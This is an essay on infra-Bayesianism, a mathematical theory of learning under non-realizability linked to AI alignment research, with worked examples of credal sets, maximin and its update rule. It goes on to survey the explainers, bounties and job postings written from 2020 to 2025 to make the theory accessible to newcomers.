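# Explainers, podcasts and mentorship for newcomers to infra-Bayesianism

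## What infra-Bayesianism is and what a newcomer must learn

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses cannot fully describe the world they act in. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, introduced it in a 2020 sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). While a Bayesian agent describes its uncertainty with one probability distribution, an infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions and plans for the worst case in the set.

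Since 2020, the founders and others have tried to bring more people into infra-Bayesianism by writing explainers, giving interviews, setting exercises, making videos and mentoring fellows. To judge those attempts, a reader needs some idea of what there is to learn and where a one-paragraph summary stops being enough.

### Priors and realizability

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which is a set of hypotheses about its environment, each with a probability. Each hypothesis specifies how likely every observation is. As it observes more, the agent shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted its observations well, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the updated probabilities.

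The usual guarantees for such an agent assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the agent considers and has a probability above zero. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, cites a classical theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which states that under realizability the agent's predictions eventually match what happens along the course of action it actually follows. The theorem does not apply without realizability, and Gelb uses coins to show how much outcomes can then vary.

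Suppose an agent assumes that it is watching independent flips of one coin and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n flips, its probability for heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the assumption is right, this probability converges to the coin's bias. If the flips instead alternate strictly between heads and tails, none of the agent's hypotheses fits, and its forecast settles at 1/2, which is poor but harmless.

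Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 flips the agent has seen 21 heads, so it gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails. By the end of them the agent gives tails a probability of about two thirds, but a run of 64 heads then begins, so the agent keeps repeating its mistake for longer each time.

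Starting with a wider prior helps the agent only up to a point. No-free-lunch theorems rule out a useful prior over every possible environment. Gelb describes a harder obstacle, irreflexivity: an agent cannot work with a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. If the agent is part of the world, a complete model of the world must contain a complete model of the agent and of everything else, so the agent cannot hold one. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, Kosoy made the same point about self-improvement, saying that an agent that reasons about changing itself has to think about itself but cannot have a perfect model of itself.

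An agent may also be unable to model other agents perfectly. If Omega, a stock character in these examples, has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because it would include a perfect model of Bob himself. Gelb quotes Kosoy's summary that Bayesian agents hold "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that irreflexivity is an obstacle to learning. In the commenter's example, an agent must discover which of two functions is labelling graphs. One function returns the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are infeasible to compute in general, but the agent can tell them apart by submitting a graph of n points with every connection present, for which the first function returns n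 and the second returns 1. The agent has then identified a hypothesis that it could not run. Another commenter accepted the example but called it contrived, because nobody can expect to find a class of hypotheses that is practical to specify, feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. The objection holds for toy problems, but the reply looks right for an agent in the real world, which is the case Kosoy and Appel had in mind.

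### Sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis leave parts of the environment unspecified. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa (2020) give the example of an agent that can learn only that every other bit in a sequence is 0. No single distribution expresses only that, because a distribution must also assign probabilities to the remaining bits. The set of all distributions under which every other bit is 0 expresses it exactly.

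A smaller example is an urn of 100 red and black balls, where an observer knows only that at most 25 are red. The observer's belief is the set of all distributions that give red a probability between 0 and 1/4. Within that range the observer has Knightian uncertainty, which means assigning no probabilities at all, rather than holding probabilities with low confidence.

Such a set is a credal set if it is closed (it contains its limit points) and convex (it contains every mixture of its members). Convexity is natural because someone who cannot rule out either of two distributions has no grounds for ruling out a coin toss between them. Credal sets are much older than infra-Bayesianism. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the philosopher Isaac Levi coined the term, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around these sets.

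An infra-Bayesian agent acts on a credal set by maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst expected result over the set is best. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind, and their paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, illustrates the rule with two slot-machine arms. The agent knows only that arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, that arm 2 pays out with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism may change both at every step. The worst case is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent pulls arm 2. It keeps pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 has been paying better, because the mechanism may be baiting it. A Bayesian agent must first pick a prior over the allowed range. A uniform prior would also lead it to arm 2, but some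 others would not, and the problem gives no basis for choosing one.

Gelb has an example with more at stake for the Bayesian. Omega, who is very good at predicting both the world and Bob, chooses one of two yes-or-no questions to ask him. Each has the answer yes with probability 1/2. Bob may decline or bet. If he bets, he gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. On either question alone the bet is worth five cents to him, so he accepts. But Omega asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one, so Bob wins only if he would be right about both, which happens a quarter of the time. His true expectation is 1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. He could avoid this loss only by supposing that his answers somehow influence the truth. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, does not commit to any one account of how Omega chooses. Whatever bets she considers, her credal set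 contains a distribution under which Omega picks the question she will lose. Betting therefore has a negative worst case and declining has a worst case of zero, so she declines.

The agent usually has many hypotheses, each a credal set, with an ordinary prior over them. It is pessimistic only within each hypothesis, about whatever that hypothesis leaves open, so it doesn't expect disaster everywhere.

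### Regret

Learning theorists measure success by regret, which is how much worse an agent does than if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. When the hypothesis is a credal set, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* instead compares the agent with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is what someone who knew the right set could guarantee. This target is easier than the best result available in the actual environment, so an agent can reach it without an exact model. Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, a 2022 advertisement for someone to explain the theory, explains the result plainly in the comments. If the true environment lies inside one of the sets in the prior, and the sets meet a learnability condition, the agent eventually does as well as one that had assumed that set from the beginning.

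Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves theorems of this type for repeated choices among arms whose payoffs follow a credal set. In one special case, total regret over N rounds grows roughly as the square root of N, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Kosoy writes that the paper covers only a small part of learning with imprecise probability.

No kind of agent can always achieve low regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) describes two environments. In one, a certain first move leads to Heaven forever and any other move leads to Hell. In the other, the outcomes are reversed, so no policy does well in both. Irrevocable moves like these are called traps, and infra-Bayesianism does not try to solve them.

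Caution can also lead to worse results, as Aryal and colleagues found in a simulation where agents chose between two arms. One arm gives higher rewards, but in risky worlds it can also give a reward of −1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agent's prior put that figure at 1%, its median regret was 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. With a correct prior, the Bayesian agent also scored 9.6. When only 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent's prior was correct, its median regret was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. In these tests, the infra-Bayesian agent did better only when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong. Critics have also objected to worst-case reasoning on broader grounds.

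### Updating, with one example worked through

Credal sets are enough for making a plan before any evidence arrives, but not for updating on evidence. The mathematics needed for updating is unfamiliar even to people who know probability well.

Take an agent with Knightian uncertainty between two hypotheses, A and B. Hypothesis A gives a piece of evidence E probability 0.5, and B gives it 0.01. If E does not occur, there is nothing to decide, and the agent receives 0.2 under A and 0.9 under B. If E occurs, the agent chooses between action x, which pays 0.8 under A and 0 under B, and action y, which pays 0.4 under A and 1 under B. (The credal set also contains the mixtures of A and B, but the worst case always falls on A or B itself, so these two suffice.)

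| How the agent evaluates | Action | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning before E | x | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.891 | **0.5** |
| | y | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.901 | 0.3 |
| After E, updating A and B separately | x | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | y | 0.4 | 1 | **0.4** |
| After E, weighting by the probability of E | x | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.01 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
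| | y | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | **0.01** |
| After E, weighting and adding the unrealised branch | x | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.891 = 0.891 | **0.5** |
| | y | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.01 + 0.891 = 0.901 | 0.3 |

Planning ahead, the agent chooses x. Then E occurs, and the agent updates in the obvious way, conditioning A and B separately on E by Bayes' rule, and still plans for the worst. Now x risks getting nothing while y guarantees 0.4, so the agent abandons its plan, even though the plan already accounted for E. An agent that updates this way lacks dynamic consistency.

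The fault is partly that conditioning each hypothesis separately discards the fact that A gave E fifty times the probability that B did. Weighting each hypothesis by the probability it gave to E keeps that information but doesn't fix the problem. The weighting shrinks B's payoffs, which makes B look even more like the worst case, so y still scores higher, 0.01 to 0.

The agent has forgotten the branch that did not happen. When it made the plan, that branch made B worth at least 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 but added only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to A. If the agent adds those amounts back, x scores 0.5 and y scores 0.3, the same as before E, so it keeps its plan.

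An infradistribution is the object that keeps these amounts on record. In the finite version that Aryal and colleagues use, it is a set of pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and b is the value already at stake in branches that did not occur. A pair values a payoff function f at λμ(f) + b, where μ(f) is the expected payoff under μ, and the agent takes the lowest value over all the pairs. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. Let L equal 1 where the evidence holds and 0 elsewhere, and let g be the payoff function. The update is then

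(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

The left part keeps the distribution only where the evidence holds. The right part moves the value of everything else into b. In the example, A ends up with weight 0.5 and b = 0.1, and B ends up with weight 0.01 and b = 0.891.

A last step rescales the results so that a payoff of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere is worth 1. In this example, subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.5 turns the scores of x and y into 0.8 and 0.4, which are their payoffs under A alone. B's offset becomes 1.582, which is higher than any payoff possible under A, so B can no longer be the worst case and drops out. This happens even though observing E did not refute B, because B's payoff on the other branch is so high that the agent need not guard against B on this one.

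Diffractor and Vanessa motivate the rule with a case in which weighting cannot help. The agent sees a fair coin land, then calls heads or tails. In one environment, the agent earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it calls, while on heads it earns 1 for calling "tails" and 0 for calling "heads". The best plan is always to call "tails", which has a worst-case expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for matching the coin. But if the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately, the two calls tie, because each earns 0 in one of the environments. Heads was equally likely in both environments, so weighting them by that probability doesn't break the tie. The agent can break it, in favour of "tails", only by counting what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails.

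A newcomer has to get used to two differences from Bayesian updating. First, the update depends on the payoff function g, so what the agent believes after seeing evidence depends on what it wants, which is never true of a Bayesian. Second, an updated credal set is in general no longer a credal set, which is why the theory requires the larger class of objects. With a single distribution and no Knightian uncertainty, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. In the comments under Abram Demski's advertisement, Kosoy credits an equivalent rule to a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler and says the novelty lies in combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, the mathematics of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards.

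### Newcomb's problem

The theory also applies to environments that respond to what an agent would do. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and a predictor has put $1 million in an opaque box only if it foresaw that the agent would take the opaque box alone. The 2020 sequence assigns an enormous reward to any outcome in which the agent acts against the prediction, while Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* treats such an outcome as a logical contradiction. In both cases, the worst case never includes a wrong prediction, so the agent compares $1 million from taking the opaque box alone with $1,000 from taking both, and takes only the opaque box.

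### Its place in the learning-theoretic agenda

Infra-Bayesianism is part of the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's wider research programme for AI alignment, and the *infra-Bayesianism* entry on nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, introduces it that way. Gelb describes a broad aim of the agenda as proving mathematical statements about how an AI will behave over time in an unknown environment. Proofs that assume realizability would not cover the cases that matter most to the agenda: AI systems that act in the physical world, run on hardware that the world can alter, modify themselves, or deal with other agents as complex as they are. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to supply hypotheses that make proofs possible in those cases.

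Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, is an alternative to infra-Bayesianism that also does without realizability. But Abram Demski points out that its guarantees limit prediction errors, and that guarantees about decisions have been hard to get from it. This difference matters a lot for safety because decisions are what cause harm.

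### The 2020 sequence and what it assumes

According to the founders, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel fleshed out the proofs and wrote everything up. The introduction gives the motivation and the coin example. The next post, "Basic Inframeasure Theory", builds up infradistributions one condition at a time until it reaches a duality theorem, which lets a reader treat an infradistribution either as a set of pairs or as a rule that assigns a value to every payoff function. It then rebuilds much of probability theory using infradistributions. "Belief Functions and Decision Theory", published the same day in August 2020, introduces policies and environments and deals with Newcomb-like problems. More posts followed in 2021, including "Inframeasures and Domain Theory" and "The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs". The later posts depend on the earlier ones. For example,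 a collection of further results by Kosoy and Appel lists "Basic Inframeasure Theory" as a mandatory prerequisite.

Diffractor and Vanessa warned at the outset that the posts build new concepts on one another and that nobody could read them in a single sitting. The general version is also more technical than the example above, since it deals with infinite histories and allows negative measures in intermediate steps. Abram Demski lists the mathematics involved as mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, with reinforcement learning theory as a bonus. Measure theory supplies the weighted distributions, and topology supplies the notions of limit and closeness used in the proofs. The duality theorem uses functional analysis and convex analysis. The sequence explains its functional analysis as it goes, but readers need to know the topology from the start. They may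 be able to follow the proofs without reinforcement learning theory, but they will struggle to see the purpose of regret bounds.

The founders no longer recommend the sequence as a starting point, and send newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. Its five parts show roughly what a newcomer now has to learn. After the motivation, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* covers only the classical theory, including policies, environments, regret, traps and learnability. The next part reworks those concepts using credal sets. Part four covers decision processes in which each step follows a credal set instead of a single distribution, and gives an algorithm for finding the best policy in them. Only part five introduces objects more general than credal sets, along with Newcomb's problem and related problems. A reader who finishes all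 five parts knows the fundamentals but has more to learn before reaching research problems.

People disagree about why newcomers have stayed out, and there are four main views. The first is that the write-ups explained the theory so badly that capable readers gave up before they reached the ideas. The second is that newcomers had too little practice, since people learn this kind of mathematics by working problems and for a long time there were hardly any to work. The third is that mentors, money and paid posts are scarce, so even a well-taught newcomer has no way to stay. The fourth is that people understood the theory well enough but doubted that it was worth the years it would take.

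## The view that the theory needed better written explanations

In March 2022, Abram Demski advertised a job for someone who could explain infra-Bayesianism better than its founders had. He thought the theory was a very promising framework for at least some of the problems of AI alignment, and he hoped that a new way of looking at such basic issues would help with other questions too. But he had met so many people who had "bounced off" the existing write-ups that he was tempted to call the experience near-universal. He also pointed to a post in which someone asked whether people had overlooked the founders' major progress report on how an agent that is part of the physical world should form beliefs about it.

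Demski's own experience is stronger evidence than those conversations. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still did not feel fluent enough to use the ideas in his own work when they seemed relevant. The comments under the advertisement also show that an interested specialist could study the theory repeatedly and still forget why it needs infradistributions. When a reader asked for an explanation in words of what an inframeasure is, Demski answered clearly until he came to why an agent can't just update every distribution in its set. There he wrote in square brackets that he was forgetting the reasons. Kosoy supplied the reason, which is dynamic consistency.

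The reader who had asked was further from understanding the theory, having given up after four posts, then gone back to one of the 2021 posts hoping for a summary and found it enormous. After some searching, the reader's best guess was that an inframeasure might be a Bayesian model whose events are themselves Bayesian agents. Another commenter, who had a background in mathematics and had once been excited about rigorous alignment work, had also given up. This commenter wrote that without already knowing what the theory was about, it wasn't clear that it was worth one's time. I think this is the best argument for paying someone to explain the theory. Newcomers have to learn a good deal of it before they can judge whether it is worth learning, so some who would have been convinced must give up before they reach that point.

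One reviewer of the sequence by Diffractor and Vanessa called it a favourite among the year's work on the theory of idealised agents, but admitted to not understanding it.

Adam Shimi, who had published the first explainer in January 2021, thought the founders were very good at giving intuitions. He attributed readers' difficulty to the complexity of the theory and to links with earlier research that the founders mentioned quickly or left implicit. If he was right, better writing could help only so much. The founders have since been more critical of their own writing. In their note at the top of the introduction, which sends beginners to Brittany Gelb, they describe the original sequence as using obsolete notation and not being optimised for teaching. Diffractor had already commented there that many of the later posts could be explained better from scratch, and was writing a "living textbook"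 that would keep up with new results. When someone compiling a curriculum asked for a public version, Diffractor instead recommended a set of exercises, which were not yet public either.

### The job and who took it

Demski wanted a good editor who could fully understand the mathematics and had good judgement about how to explain it. He had not settled the duties, but he expected them to include writing new explanations of the theory from the ground up, helping with a textbook and an exercise sheet, and working on further posts. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, soon passed the advertisement on from the alignment forums to a chat server for category theorists, who study mathematical structures at a very abstract level. Rogers described AI safety as a fragmented field with a few very advanced frameworks that few people could follow, and remarked that the advertisement gave little detail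 about its topic.

In the comments, one reader asked for something a lay reader could follow. Another suggested an FAQ or a text made up only of examples, but mainly wanted a clean, self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that gave the main insight and left some things informal. This reader complained that everything available was either very informal, like the newsletter summary by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, or the full sequence. A third commenter doubted the plan of hiring one person, because the job required somebody to understand the whole theory before contributing anything, while a wiki would let people improve whichever part they understood.

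Someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who produced some outputs. The reply was only "Yes", and no public statement seems to identify the person. The most likely candidate is Gelb, who writes in the acknowledgements of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski worked) commissioned the work and that she continued it in CORAL, Kosoy's research group. Hers is the only written explainer known to have been commissioned, and it closely matches the duties in the advertisement. But she does not mention the advertisement, so the connection is an inference. If it is correct, the job produced what Demski asked for, about three years later.

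### The explainers of 2021 and 2022

Shimi wrote for people who planned to read the sequence and needed an overview. He suggested reading his post either quickly in one sitting or in detail over two hours to an afternoon. He first set out three beliefs needed for the research to make sense: that alignment needs more than experimental guarantees, that the guarantees must come from a mathematical theory, and that a theory of reinforcement learning is the best candidate. He thought that most alignment researchers accepted the first belief but that the second was a major source of disagreement.

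Shimi's most useful contribution was to simplify the theory to the case of finitely many outcomes. The founders define their objects over possibly infinite sets of outcomes, which requires functional analysis, and Shimi reports going back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages to follow it. With only n possible outcomes, a measure is a list of n numbers, the weights of the outcomes. Adding one more number for the value at stake elsewhere gives a point in a space of n + 1 dimensions. A payoff function is also a list of n numbers, with a 1 added at the end. The value of a point is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and the value of an infradistribution is the smallest such sum over its points. A reader who knows some linear algebra can follow this version. Shimi did not try to cover every proof and result, partly because he wasn't sure he understood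 them all.

Jan Kirchner's *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022) goes straight to the update rule and explains it with pictures and high-school mathematics. In his example, someone is feeling for a smartphone in a dark room. Their vague memory of where it is serves as the prior, a blinking red light is the evidence, and Bayes' rule shifts a bell curve towards the light. Kirchner then supposes that the person has two bell curves and doesn't know how much weight to give each. He applies the founders' rule to both, using two values of g, the payoff on the branch that did not occur. When g is 0 everywhere, each curve updates in nearly the ordinary way, but when g is 1, the curve that predicted the light badly rises sharply. Kirchner interprets this as a very cautious strategy, perhaps suited to settings where rare events are catastrophic.

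That interpretation looks backwards. The offset b is what shoots up, and under maximin a hypothesis with a large offset matters less. Take hypotheses A and B from the worked example, which gave the evidence probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, and set g to 1. A payoff of f after the evidence is then worth 0.5 + 0.5f under A and 0.99 + 0.01f under B. B never scores below 0.99, so A is the worst case unless the payoff under A exceeds 0.98, and the agent can almost ignore B. With g at 0, the same payoffs are worth 0.5f and 0.01f, and B, the bad predictor, nearly always sets the worst case. The caution Kirchner describes therefore arises when g is 0, not 1. He admitted that he had read the founders' motivation for the rule at least twice and did not understand even the first part.

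Kirchner's post left one commenter more confused, and they wanted to know what kind of object each symbol stood for and how g related to anything else. Kirchner agreed that he had been too hand-wavy. He said he had derived the equations in his notes, but a rigorous version would have needed an annoying amount of measure theory.

Thomas Larsen wrote *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022) for people who did not want to start with the mathematics, and he assumed little knowledge beyond expected values. In his first example, the world consists of two bits. An agent gives some probability to 00, 01 and 10 but none to 11, the true world. When it sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes wrongly certain that the second is 0. Larsen goes on to convex sets of distributions and maximin, then devotes more than half of the post to Newcomb's problem and its variants.

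In the hardest variant, both boxes are transparent. One box holds $1, and Omega puts $100 in the other only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box full, would take it alone. The founders' Nirvana trick, which assigns an infinite reward to acting against the prediction, fails here. If the box is empty, the agent never shows what it would have done with a full one, so a wrong prediction about that choice doesn't trigger the reward. Larsen works through the four possible policies and finds that maximin cannot distinguish the best one from always taking both boxes, because each guarantees only $1. The solution is to let Omega err with some small probability. Every wrong prediction then carries some chance of an infinite reward, so none can be the worst case, and the agent takes the $100 box alone when it is full.

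The mathematics had kept one reader from looking into the theory more deeply, but that reader now found infradistributions "really intuitive". Other readers asked about things Larsen had left out, including how the agent decides which environments belong in the set, whether it weighs the distributions by how well they fit what it has observed, and whether planning for the worst would make it do crazy things if the set is very wide. Larsen told one questioner that they had missed nothing obvious and that the general framework was very complicated. He had introduced infradistributions as convex sets of distributions, and this reply was the first time he mentioned the weights and the record of value on other branches that the founders' version needs.

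### The 2023 bounty and two more attempts

Almost exactly a year after Demski's advertisement, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023) offered money for another explainer in *$500 Bounty/Contest*. He suspected that infra-Bayesianism was ordinary game theory in needlessly abstract language. On his reading, the agent plays a zero-sum game against an adversary, who picks the worst value for anything the agent wants guarantees about, and the theory's sets are convex because the adversary can randomise between its options. Wentworth asked for the main definitions and results in those terms and had no interest in the measure theory. He also entered his own three-paragraph sketch, so that others would have to add something to it to win any money.

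Readers added $980 to his $500. One of them recalled Kosoy saying that the game-theoretic view basically works and that she had a result about the equivalence. People were offering nearly $1,500 for a translation of ideas they could probably have followed in their own vocabulary, which suggests that the mathematics was not the only obstacle.

David Matolcsi (2023) responded with *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, which requires almost no mathematics. In it, the agent imagines that a malevolent deity, Murphy, controls the environment. Murphy knows the agent's whole policy from the start and wants the agent to do as badly as possible, but some law limits what Murphy can do. The agent's hypotheses are about that law, and learning means finding out how much it restricts Murphy.

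Matolcsi's main example is an agent that has to guess the next bit of a sequence. Each bit depends on whether its position is square-free, meaning not divisible by any square above 1. No multiple of four is square-free, so every fourth bit is the same. Suppose a classical agent has low regret on every sequence that a finite-state machine (a device with a fixed number of internal states) can generate. This guarantees nothing about its regret on the square-free sequence, since no such machine can generate that sequence for long. One could change the agent's policy so that it guesses wrongly for as long as it sees the square-free pattern, and its regret on the sequences it was built for would hardly change.

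Now suppose an infra-Bayesian agent has low regret against every law under which a finite-state machine fixes some of the bits and Murphy picks the rest. One of those laws fixes only every fourth bit. Someone who knew only that law could guarantee getting a quarter of the bits right. The law allows Murphy to produce the square-free sequence, so an agent that scored well below a quarter on that sequence would have high regret against the law. Since the agent has low regret by assumption, it must get at least about a quarter of the sequence's bits right in the long run.

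However, nothing guarantees that the bits the agent gets right are the fourth ones. Matolcsi was only moderately satisfied with this, while Kosoy held that the agent's overall success is what counts. She added in the comments that guessing those bits wrong might make other bits easier to guess.

In *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes*, Wentworth announced that no entry had done exactly what he asked, and gave Matolcsi 75% of the prize money, or $1,110. He judged Matolcsi's entry the best conceptual explanation he had seen, and the only introduction to use a substantially different frame from the original. Its main gap was that it connected none of the concepts to the mathematics. A reading group that discussed the post wanted a paragraph on convexity, which Matolcsi had already included. He had explained that adding all the mixtures of the distributions in a set does not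 give Murphy a worse one to pick, so one may as well include them. The group also asked whether anyone could trick the agent into a series of bets that was bound to lose money. Matolcsi was fairly sure that nobody could, because an agent with Knightian uncertainty about a bet can refuse both sides of it.

Another explainer, "Untangling Infrabayesianism", came out on 1 August 2023, three months after the bounty deadline. The 28-page PDF, about 12,000 words long, is for readers who know some decision theory, linear algebra and basic topology, and enough measure theory to define an integral. Its writer blamed the original's unclear or missing notation and replaced much of it, so it helped not to have studied the original closely. But the prerequisites still stopped people. Part of the discussion under the post was about a side remark on why one cannot assign a size to every subset of an interval,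 which is standard measure theory and not specific to infra-Bayesianism.

One reader there could follow neither the sequence nor the new version, and asked whether the heavy mathematics was necessary. Another wanted a one-page elevator pitch, arguing that nobody would start on 12,000 words without knowing what the theory promised. A reader then wrote the pitch in the comments, explaining that the agent can be at least 10% confident that it will rain tomorrow and at least 75% confident that it won't, and have no opinion about whether the chance of rain is 15% or 20%. The writer of the PDF confirmed that this was roughly correct. When asked for a version in very plain words, the writer hesitated because the foundations had "been changed a bunch" in the meantime, and offered a short note on motivation instead.

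*An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2023) is pitched at a lower level, close to that of a high-school probability class. It is a summary built around simple exercises, with answers at the back, for readers who learn by doing the calculations. CarolusRenniusVitellius posted it in September 2023 as "80%-baked", with the answer sheet unfinished, and invited corrections. The post drew no comments, although the writer of the longer PDF recommended it to anyone who found that PDF too technical.

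### Gelb's sequence

Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* comes closest to what Demski had in mind. It is for readers who are willing to do mathematics but need not know reinforcement learning. Gelb introduces credal sets before the general case, the reverse of the founders' order. The long proofs are in separate posts, so readers can accept a theorem without working through its proof. Gelb also illustrates abstract definitions with small examples. To introduce infrakernels, which assign a credal set to each input, she uses three people and the number of cats each owns. William certainly has two, Carl certainly doesn't have two, and nothing is known about how many Amalie has.

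It is still demanding. The third part relies on compactness and on a way of measuring the distance between sets of distributions, so a reader unfamiliar with topological spaces will struggle. The first part alone is a better choice for a lay reader or someone who wants a one-page pitch. One commenter called it the best explanation of its subject they had seen.

The comments under the third part differ in kind from those of 2022. One reader caught a mistake in how Gelb had described the set of all policies. Two others, discussing the definition of regret, asked why an agent should assign probabilities to its hypotheses if it refuses to assign any to what happens within a hypothesis. The answer was that the exact truth lies outside the agent's hypotheses, but one of them probably describes it coarsely, and an agent can reasonably give more weight to simpler descriptions. People who ask such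 questions have understood the definitions and are testing them. But the readers of 2025 may have been better prepared, so Gelb's explanations may not account for all of the difference.

### What the explainers do with the update rule

The update rule is a fair test of this view, since it is the point that Demski forgot. Shimi gives the best explanation of why the rule exists. He explains separately why it needs the weight λ and the offset b, and illustrates the offset with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only in return for payment in town. A traveller who always does what is best at the time won't pay on arrival, and the driver can tell, so the traveller stays in the desert. The example is easy to remember, but it depends on the driver's ability to predict, while the inconsistency in infra-Bayesian updating can arise without a predictor.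 Shimi refers readers to the founders' own example for that inconsistency.

Kirchner gives the formula for the update rule without the reason for it and misjudges its effect. Larsen leaves the rule out. Matolcsi has no formal rule either, but his account has less need for one, because his agent chooses a complete policy at the start and Murphy responds to the whole policy. An agent that decides in advance what it will do in every situation, and sticks to that, cannot be dynamically inconsistent. The update rule then serves only to work out the policy step by step. Gelb also builds her account around whole policies, and she does not list the update rule among the topics for any of her five parts.

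The explainer that won the bounty and the one the founders recommend both leave out the idea that made the original so hard. Kosoy's reply to Demski suggests this is reasonable. She was not sure that a good update rule had been necessary for the theory's guarantees, and thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice. She also did not yet know how general the infradistributions needed to be. Newcomers who struggled through the general theory in 2020 may have learned more of it than they needed for research.

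Leaving the rule out can lead readers to misunderstand the theory. The reader who could not follow the 2023 PDF was tempted to sum up the theory as keeping a convex set of distributions, striking out any that the evidence makes impossible, and choosing by the worst of the rest. The reader suspected that this was wrong but could not say why. It is wrong because the agent in the worked example followed this recipe, and it planned on x and then switched to y. The founders designed infradistributions to avoid this mistake, but an interested reader still arrived at it three years after the first posts.

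### Did better explanations help?

People kept requesting introductions after each new explainer, at least until 2025. They asked variously for a lay version, a short article, a translation into game theory and a single page. No one text could have met all of these requests, so their persistence doesn't rule out a lack of good written explanations as the obstacle. Someone who wants a single page is deciding whether to begin, and will not become a researcher by reading it. Demski complained that he could not use the theory in his own work, and Larsen's and Matolcsi's posts were never meant to fix that.

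Recurring misunderstandings are better evidence for this view than recurring requests for explanations. Under the original introduction, a commenter worried that an agent facing a game of chance and a possible meteor strike would spend its time on tearful goodbyes. The reader of Larsen's post who feared crazy behaviour and the reader of Matolcsi's who called the theory "maximally paranoid" had much the same worry. Diffractor had answered the first commenter with a short argument. Suppose the agent gives 95% probability to an ordinary game in which one arm pays 0.7 and the other 0.4, and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything might happen, including a meteor strike. The worst case under the second hypothesis is 0 whichever arm the agent pulls, so the arms score 0.665 and 0.38, and the agent plays as if there were no meteor. Only an agent with Knightian uncertainty about the meteor itself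 would behave as the commenter feared. This answer stayed in a comment thread, and later readers raised the worry again. In this case the problem was the writing, and a wiki might have fixed it.

The explainers before Gelb's were also a weak test of the view. Their writers were mostly still learning the subject and described their work as a best guess, a first draft or not quite finished. None of them was the person Demski had advertised for, someone with a full command of the mathematics and time to write. The founders had that command but kept improving the theory instead. That was probably the right use of their time, but it left the existing explanations out of date. The original sequence uses rewards, belief functions and crisp infradistributions, where Gelb uses losses, causal laws and credal sets. In 2023, Matolcsi had to warn readers that Larsen's post, then less than a year old,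 relied on an older framework. In the newer one, an agent that defies a prediction has all its losses wiped out instead of receiving an infinite reward, and one of Matolcsi's readers asked how that was any less contrived.

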